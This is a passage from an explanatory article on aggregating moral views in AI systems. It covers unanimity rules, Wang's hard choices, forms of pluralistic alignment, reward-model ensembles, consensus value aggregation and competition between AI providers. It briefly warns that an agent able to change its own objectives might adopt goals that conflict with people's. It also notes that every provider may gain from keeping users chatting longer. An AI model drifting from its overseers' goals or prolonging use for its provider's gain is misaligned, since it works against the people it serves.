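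This unanimity rule drops completeness, which is also one way to avoid Arrow's impossibility result. It can't rank options in a circle, because one option ranks above another only if every model agrees. But it may leave too much undecided. Wang's models differ only slightly in their weights, while the clinic's agents hold different moral theories. In the original clinic case, the agents don't agree about any pair of options, so a unanimity rule wouldn't rank any of them.

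The range of weights also determines which choices are hard. If the second model's weights were 55:45, both models would rank pressing the patient higher, and the choice would no longer be hard. Someone has to decide which weights are permissible, so Baum and Slavkovik's argument applies here too. The models' rankings might also differ because one model had poor training data, and the difference would then be a sign of error. Wang presents the ensemble as a conceptual proposal and doesn't test it.

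Wang sees three ways for a system to respond once it has identified a hard choice. It can hand the decision to a person, pick at random, or resolve the conflict by changing its own objectives, roughly as people do when they reconsider what matters to them. Picking at random is fine for choosing between Lisbon and Barcelona for a holiday, but would seem inappropriate for Sartre's student. Wang knows of no technology that lets AI agents change their objectives as autonomously as people can, and warns that an agent free to do so might adopt goals that conflict with ours.

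Handing the decision to a person is the best of the three for the clinic, provided that someone is available before the partner is exposed. It wouldn't work for a driverless car, which may face many hard choices a minute and couldn't safely return control to the driver each time. The clinic's assistant also needs a default for when nobody answers, and setting it means choosing between the partner's safety and the patient's trust. A doctor has no better formula for weighing the two, but can talk to the patient first and take responsibility for the decision afterwards.

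## How ensembles relate to pluralistic alignment

Pluralistic alignment means designing AI to serve people with differing values by showing, adopting or reflecting the range of their views. Wu and colleagues present MCF-CVA as a foundation for it. But combining five moral views may not make the system pluralistic, because its users see one short reply, which can leave out most of those views.

### Three forms of pluralism

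*A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore et al., 2024) defines three ways for a model to be pluralistic, all of which concern its answers, not its internal design.

- *Overton pluralism*: the model gives all the reasonable answers to a question, as a list or in one response that covers them. An answer is reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if a significant part of the population would agree with it. The name comes from the Overton window, the range of political ideas that the public finds acceptable at a given time.
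- *Steerable pluralism*: when someone specifies a value, a theory or a group's perspective, the model's answer faithfully reflects it.
- *Distributional pluralism*: the model gives each answer as often as the members of a chosen population would.

Each form of pluralism leaves a moral choice to the designer. Overton pluralism suits advice, but the designer has to decide which answers are reasonable, and defining "reasonable" too broadly gives fringe views equal standing. Steerable pluralism suits personal assistants, but the designer has to decide which views the model should refuse to adopt, and broad labels for groups invite stereotypes. Distributional pluralism suits simulated opinion surveys, but the designer has to choose a target population, and the model reproduces that population's harmful opinions in proportion to how common they are.

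To test an ensemble against these definitions, suppose 60% of its agents answer yes to a moral question and 40% answer no, as does the public. A majority vote gives yes every time. Its total variation distance from the public's answers is half the sum of the absolute differences in probability, or (|1 − 0.6| + |0 − 0.4|) / 2 = 0.4. The table compares four ways of using the same agents.

| Output | Overton | Steerable | Distributional |
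|---|---|---|---|
| The majority's answer | No | No | No, off by 0.4 |
| The answer of one agent picked at random | No | No | Yes |
| Both answers, with reasons | Yes | No | No, it never picks one |
| The answer of an agent the user picks | No | Yes | Only if users pick in the public's proportions |

Compromise can do even worse than majority voting on the distributional test. If the weights in the original clinic case were shares of the public, 40% would want to tell the partner, 35% to keep the confidence and 25% to press the patient. Always pressing the patient is 0.75 away from that distribution, while always telling the partner is only 0.6 away. Yet pressing the patient is the only option that no agent ranks last. Matching a population's views is a different goal from finding an option it can accept, and a system that has to act usually needs to do the second. Sorensen and colleagues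 also note that randomness is undesirable when a model's behaviour has to be tightly controlled.

So having many agents is not sufficient for pluralism. It isn't necessary either, since a single model can list both answers, argue as a Kantian when asked, or say yes 60% of the time. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes training one small model to give plural answers without community-specific models or a separate model to merge their outputs. Separate agents are worth having for pluralism only if they supply views a single model would miss or distort.

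### Designs that keep several views in the output

The best-known design built around all three forms comes from Feng, Sorensen and colleagues (2024), in *Modular Pluralism*. A large main model works with six smaller "community models", which the researchers fine-tuned on news or social media from the American left, centre and right. Each community model comments on the user's question, and the main model uses the comments in one of three ways:

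- In Overton mode, it summarises all of them in one response.
- In steerable mode, it picks the comment that best reflects the requested perspective and bases its answer on that.
- In distributional mode, it reads each comment separately and produces a set of probabilities for the possible answers. The system then averages these sets, weighting each community by its share of the population.

The table shows some results with ChatGPT as the main model.

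| Test | ChatGPT alone | ChatGPT told to be diverse | With community models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judging whether a given value supports or opposes an action (accuracy) | 60.0% | 65.9% | 73.0% |
| Predicting a given American group's most common survey answer (accuracy) | 53.1% | 48.9% | 56.4% |
| Distance from the survey answers of various countries (lower is better) | 0.435 | 0.390 | 0.316 |

These results improve on those from a simple instruction. On the last test, a version of the main model without alignment training did even better, scoring 0.274 when used with the community models. This fits evidence from Sorensen and colleagues that standard alignment training can make models less representative of the range of answers in a population.

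The Overton results look weaker in absolute terms. Feng and colleagues measured how many of the values relevant to a situation appeared in the response, using a program that judges whether one text implies another. The community models raised coverage by 28% to 50% over the strongest alternative, but the ChatGPT version covered only 29% of the values. Adding models trained on cultural norms from different continents raised this to 38%.

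The main model also filters the community models' comments and adds material of its own. On average, 51% of the comments were reflected in the final response, so a community with its own model in the system has only about an even chance of having its comment used. An average of 34% of the response's sentences drew on none of the comments. Feng and colleagues found no significant overall bias against left, centre or right in what the main model dropped.

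The strongest argument for using separate models in pluralistic alignment is that a designer can add one without retraining the others. When Feng and colleagues added a model for Asian cultures, the system's distance from survey answers in Japan and India fell by about 5%. Adding a model for African cultures reduced the distance for Nigeria and Kenya by about 7%. Results for unrelated communities stayed about the same.

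#### Health questions

The approach did not transfer well to medicine. In *Pluralistic Alignment for Healthcare*, Zhong, Shetty and colleagues (2025) tested it on moral questions about health with seven main models. For six of them, adding the community models reduced the share of relevant values that the responses covered. ChatGPT's coverage fell from 26.7% to 18.1%. A plausible reason is that political commentators have little to say about most medical dilemmas, and summarising them leaves less room for what the main model would have mentioned on its own.

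Zhong and colleagues' system, EthosAgents, replaces the fixed communities with six personas that a language model invents for each case. One persona, the Public Health Steward, has collective well-being as its core value, utilitarianism as its ethical framework and a duty to reduce harm to the population. EthosAgents covered more values than the main model alone for five of the seven main models, with the largest gain from 32.4% to 44.3%. The exceptions were ChatGPT and Gemma, which did better on their own. EthosAgents also matched population answers best, and it was the best at adopting a requested value with nearly all the main models.

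Part of the improvement may come from better writing, because newer models from DeepSeek and Qwen wrote the personas and their comments. The main comparison includes the Qwen model's direct answers to the question, but not the DeepSeek models'. The invented personas also don't represent any particular people. That is acceptable if the aim is to remind a doctor of neglected considerations, but it gives patients no say.

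### Matching how people divide

Developers usually train a language model to score well on a single reward model. If 60% of people prefer answer A to answer B, the language model learns to favour A, and the other 40% lose their influence. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues, 2025) instead proposes training an ensemble of reward models, each of which can be used to train its own language model.

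For a given question and pair of answers, let p* be the share of annotators who prefer the first answer, and let p̂ be the total weight of the reward models that score it higher. The ensemble is ε-pairwise calibrated if the average of (p̂ − p*)² over questions and pairs is at most ε. In the 60–40 case, a single reward model scores one answer higher, so p̂ is 0 or 1 and the squared error is at least 0.4² = 0.16. The error is zero for an ensemble of two models if the one that scores the majority's answer higher has weight 0.6 and the one that scores the other answer higher has weight 0.4.

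An ensemble with one reward model per annotator would be perfectly calibrated but impractically large. Halpern and colleagues prove that a size proportional to 1/ε is enough to keep the average squared error within ε, however many annotators there are. This is because, if a designer could copy the preferences of k randomly chosen annotators, the expected squared error for a pair would be p*(1 − p*)/k, which is at most 1/(4k). Twenty-five reward models would therefore bring the average squared error down to at most 0.01, or a typical error of 10 percentage points.

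The proof shows that a small ensemble exists but doesn't show how to find it. Finding a perfectly calibrated one is NP-hard, even for a single question when we know exactly how people divide on it, so no known method is fast in every case. Halpern and colleagues therefore use a shortcut. They train one reward model on the vote shares, train the next on the remaining error, readjust the weights and repeat.

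In tests on four datasets with an 8-billion-parameter language model, ensembles of two to four reward models matched the vote shares on new questions better than even a perfect single reward model that always picks one answer could. The gains levelled off at around six reward models. The reward models also ranked answers differently, so they were not near-copies of each other.

The comparison somewhat favours the ensemble, because a model that always picks one answer can't match a divided vote. A single model that predicts "60% will prefer A" could match it, but would lack separate, consistent viewpoints that could each guide their own language model.

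However, those viewpoints may not belong to anyone. Suppose the public divides evenly on assisted dying and evenly on animal testing. The vote shares would be the same whether the people who support one support or oppose the other. Halpern and colleagues accept that nobody can recover the real groups from such data, so an ensemble could contain two outlooks that no actual person holds.

Public preferences between pairs of answers also reveal little about first choices. If half the public ranks the clinic's options T, P, K and the other half ranks them K, P, T, every pair divides 50–50 and nobody puts pressing the patient (P) first. If all six possible rankings are equally common, every pair still divides 50–50, but a third of the public puts P first. A perfectly calibrated ensemble could therefore suggest either level of first-choice support for P.

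Another theorem in the paper shows that removing extreme reward models, as a designer might want to do, need not ruin the calibration, but the guarantee is loose when people disagree a lot. In one of the datasets, about 26% of annotators are in the minority on an average pair, so even the best reward model disagrees with about 26% of judgments. At that level, the theorem gives a better guarantee than an even split on every pair only when the removed models disagree with more than 78% of judgments. A reward model could be quite extreme and still disagree with less than 78%.

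A trained ensemble can serve any of the three forms of pluralism. It can show answers from all its language models, use the model that suits the user, or pick a model at random according to the weights. Halpern and colleagues also suggest condensing the answers into a consensus statement, but this would lose much of the variety that training preserved.

### One value system for everyone

Some researchers use "pluralistic" for systems that take in many value systems and return one. Lera-Leri, Bistaffa and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Pluralistic Value Alignment*, combine the values of 34 countries using answers to the European Values Study. Their example has two values, religiosity and permissiveness, and two actions, adoption by same-sex couples and divorce. Each country has a number for how strongly it prefers one value to the other, and a score from −1 to 1 for how each value judges each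 action. If xᵢ is a country's number and wᵢ is its weight, the consensus is the x that minimises

(Σ wᵢ |xᵢ − x|^p)^(1/p)

The exponent p determines how sensitive the method is to outliers. With p = 1, it minimises total disagreement and gives the weighted median, which Lera-Leri and colleagues call the utilitarian solution. With p = 2, it gives the weighted average. As p approaches infinity, it minimises the largest single disagreement, which they call the egalitarian solution, and the weights stop affecting the result.

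| Weights | p | Preference for religiosity | Adoption, judged by religiosity | Adoption, judged by permissiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 1 | 0.504 | −0.288 | −0.054 |
| By population | 1 | 0.444 | 0.007 | 0.187 |
| Either | ∞ | 0.580 | −0.158 | −0.077 |

If every country counts equally, the European consensus slightly prefers religiosity and disapproves of adoption by same-sex couples. If every person counts equally, it prefers permissiveness and accepts adoption. The egalitarian version returns to religiosity and disapproval. It is an odd kind of equality, because its preference of 0.58 is the midpoint between Georgia at 0.94 and Czechia at 0.22, and the other 32 countries could move anywhere between those two without changing it. Lera-Leri and colleagues are open about how much the parameters matter. *Aggregating value systems for decision support* (Lera-Leri, Liscio and colleagues,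 2024), a later version of the work, also measures what is lost by moving away from the majority to include the minority.

Someone still has to choose p. In *Hierarchical Consensus Value Aggregation for Value-Aligned Multi-Agent Systems*, Trevorrow and Ajmeri let the people concerned choose it. Their method, HCVA, treats agreement with the statement that differences in living standards should be small as support for the egalitarian end of the scale. It combines these preferences into one value of p, then uses that p to combine everything else.

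HCVA arrived at p = 2.5 on data from the European Social Survey. Trevorrow and Ajmeri gave each country's vote to whichever of five consensus systems was closest to its values. HCVA got 10 votes and the runner-up got 7. The runner-up uses the p at which the consensus is equally far from the utilitarian and egalitarian ones. The five systems were nearly identical, though. Their preference for tradition over enjoyment ranged only from 0.35 to 0.37, and their support for a Europe-wide benefit scheme from −0.02 to 0. The typical country was also further from HCVA's consensus than from the runner-up's. The runner-up won with seven of eight sets of artificial preferences about p.

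HCVA also still leaves the designer with a choice, because combining people's preferences about p requires a value of p. Trevorrow and Ajmeri try many values and average the results, but nobody voted for that rule either. Wanting smaller differences in living standards is also different from wanting Georgia and Czechia to settle a question between them.

A single consensus system meets none of Sorensen and colleagues' three definitions of pluralism, because it gives everyone the same answer. That is unavoidable for some decisions, such as the design of a common European benefit scheme, since citizens can't each have their own version. A consensus method is reasonable for such decisions, provided that the people affected can see and challenge the weights and the exponent.

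### Leaving the views in separate systems

For many AI decisions, people could use different systems. Libert and colleagues note that stakeholders can set their own targets instead of having someone aggregate them. In other work, they argue that no single system can be fairly aligned with several stakeholders. The impossibility theorems don't support a claim that strong, because they only rule out particular combinations of conditions.

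*Societal and technological progress as sewing an ever-growing … quilt* (2025) criticises an assumption behind much alignment work, that rational people would agree on one ethics if they could talk for long enough under ideal conditions. It treats lasting disagreement as normal, and recommends letting communities customise their systems and dividing governance among many centres. *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024) similarly denies that people's differing moralities rest on a shared human core. This is a good objection to a designer who expects a moral ensemble to converge on the truth, but it has less force against one who only wants a workable compromise.

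Lehrer (2025), president of the R Street Institute, a policy organisation, makes the policy case for pluralism in *AI Safety Requires Pluralism, Not a Single Moral Operating System*. He argues that people already live under different moral codes in different roles. Medical ethics requires a doctor to confess an error, while a lawyer advising the doctor has to recommend silence, and neither code is wrong. He would hold AI systems that do dangerous specialised work to the code of their profession, with some form of licensing. General-purpose systems could develop different moral outlooks, and the law would regulate their actions but not the opinions they express. He also wants governments to protect open-source models so that no company or state defines morality for all of them.

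His main safety argument is that if all systems share the same assumptions, one flaw could spread through billions of them, whereas diversity would limit the spread. However, diversity can also make it more likely that at least one system is flawed. Suppose each of ten independent designs has a 1% chance of a disastrous moral flaw. The chance that all ten have one is negligible, but the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 9.6%. With ten copies of one design, there is a 1% chance that all are flawed and a 99% chance that none are. Diversity is therefore safer if sound systems can contain a flawed one, but more dangerous if a single flawed system can do irreversible harm, for example by helping someone build a weapon.

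Lehrer also describes today's AI systems as far from uniform. They differ in architecture and ownership, but Huang and colleagues found nearly identical value priorities in ten models from American and Chinese companies. Different companies can easily produce models with the same moral outlook, so protecting competition might not protect moral diversity.

### Competition between misaligned models

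Separate systems could also give a user the benefits of an aligned model even if none of them is aligned. Collina, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Alignment via Competition*, give a condition for this. Let u(a, y) be how good action a is for the user if the state of the world is y, and let Uᵢ(a, y) be how good it is for AI provider i. The condition is that there are non-negative weights wᵢ, adding up to at most 1, and a constant c such that for every action and state,

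|Σ wᵢUᵢ(a, y) + c − u(a, y)| ≤ ε

In other words, some weighted average of the providers' goals is within ε of the user's goals. The user's goals must therefore lie in or near the convex hull of the providers' goals, which is the set of all such averages.

Collina and colleagues use the example of a doctor who consults models sponsored by drug companies. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose drug A is worth 6 to the patient and drug B is worth 7. Company A's model rates them 8 and 5, because the company gains when its own drug sells and loses when its rival's does. Company B's model rates them 4 and 9. Company A's model would recommend the worse drug, but averaging the two models' ratings cancels out the commercial biases and gives the correct values of 6 and 7.

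Nobody has to calculate this average. In one version of the theory, each provider commits to a way of answering, and the user tries them all and keeps the one that helps most. Collina and colleagues prove that at equilibrium, where no provider gains by changing its behaviour alone, the user does at most 2ε worse than she would with a perfectly aligned model. Suppose she did worse than that. Any provider could then win her over by behaving like a perfectly aligned model. At equilibrium no provider gains by doing so, so none prefers the outcome that is best for her. But a mixture of the providers' goals is nearly the same as hers, so that outcome can be at most 2ε better for her, which contradicts the assumption.

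To test whether the condition is realistic, they had a language model score 1,000 moral scenarios as an ordinary person would. They then used 100 reworded versions of the prompt to create slightly misaligned models. The best weighted mixture of these models had about 52% less squared error than the best single one. For film ratings by real people, the reduction was 71% to 75%. An unweighted average did badly, and for films it was worse than the best single model. They got similar results with personas such as a utilitarian, a deontologist and a legal analyst. On American opinion surveys, mixtures of nine language models also matched individual people's answers better than any single model did.

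These experiments show that a good mixture often exists, at least when researchers fit the weights to answers they already have. They don't show that competition between companies would produce it. Collina and colleagues simulated that competition with up to six providers and a handful of actions, and the user always did at least as well as the theory predicts. Adding a second provider usually improved the user's results significantly. But they acknowledge that real providers may never reach equilibrium, and that the theory assumes a user who evaluates and uses the models perfectly.

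Shared biases are a more basic problem. If every provider profits when users keep chatting, every mixture of their goals includes a bias toward longer chats. Competition can't remove this bias, just as averaging can't remove an error that all the agents share.

The original theory also covers only one user, or many users with the same goals. *Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition* (2026) extends it to users who want different things. If providers can treat each user differently, every user can get the benefits of a fully aligned model under a fairly simple condition. If providers must offer everyone the same model, the result needs a stronger condition and further assumptions.

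### What each approach gives up

Supporters of separate systems say that merging different moral views into one system loses those views. The evidence on ensembles gives this some support, since even a system designed to preserve different views dropped about half of its communities' comments. *Societal and technological progress* warns that one-size-fits-all alignment will provoke resistance and erode trust. A merged system also leaves a dissatisfied user with no other system to switch to.

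Supporters of merging can answer that separate systems only move the conflict elsewhere. Halpern and colleagues keep their ensembles small, partly because extreme personalisation can reinforce people's biases and create echo chambers. A more serious problem is that a system can pursue its users' goals perfectly and openly while harming people who don't use it. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (LaCroix, 2026) argues that the useful question is whether a system is aligned enough, for whom and with what downsides.

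In the clinic example, if patients could choose their own assistants, many who wanted to hide an infection would choose one that always keeps secrets. The market would serve these patients well, but their partners aren't customers and have no influence on the choice. Lehrer would leave such conflicts to the law, so a legislature or a court would do the merging.

The clinic can use different approaches for different tasks. Patients could discuss their situation with an assistant that shares their religious or moral outlook, since that conversation mainly concerns them. The rule on when to contact a partner would have to be the same for everyone, and both patients and partners should have a say in writing it.
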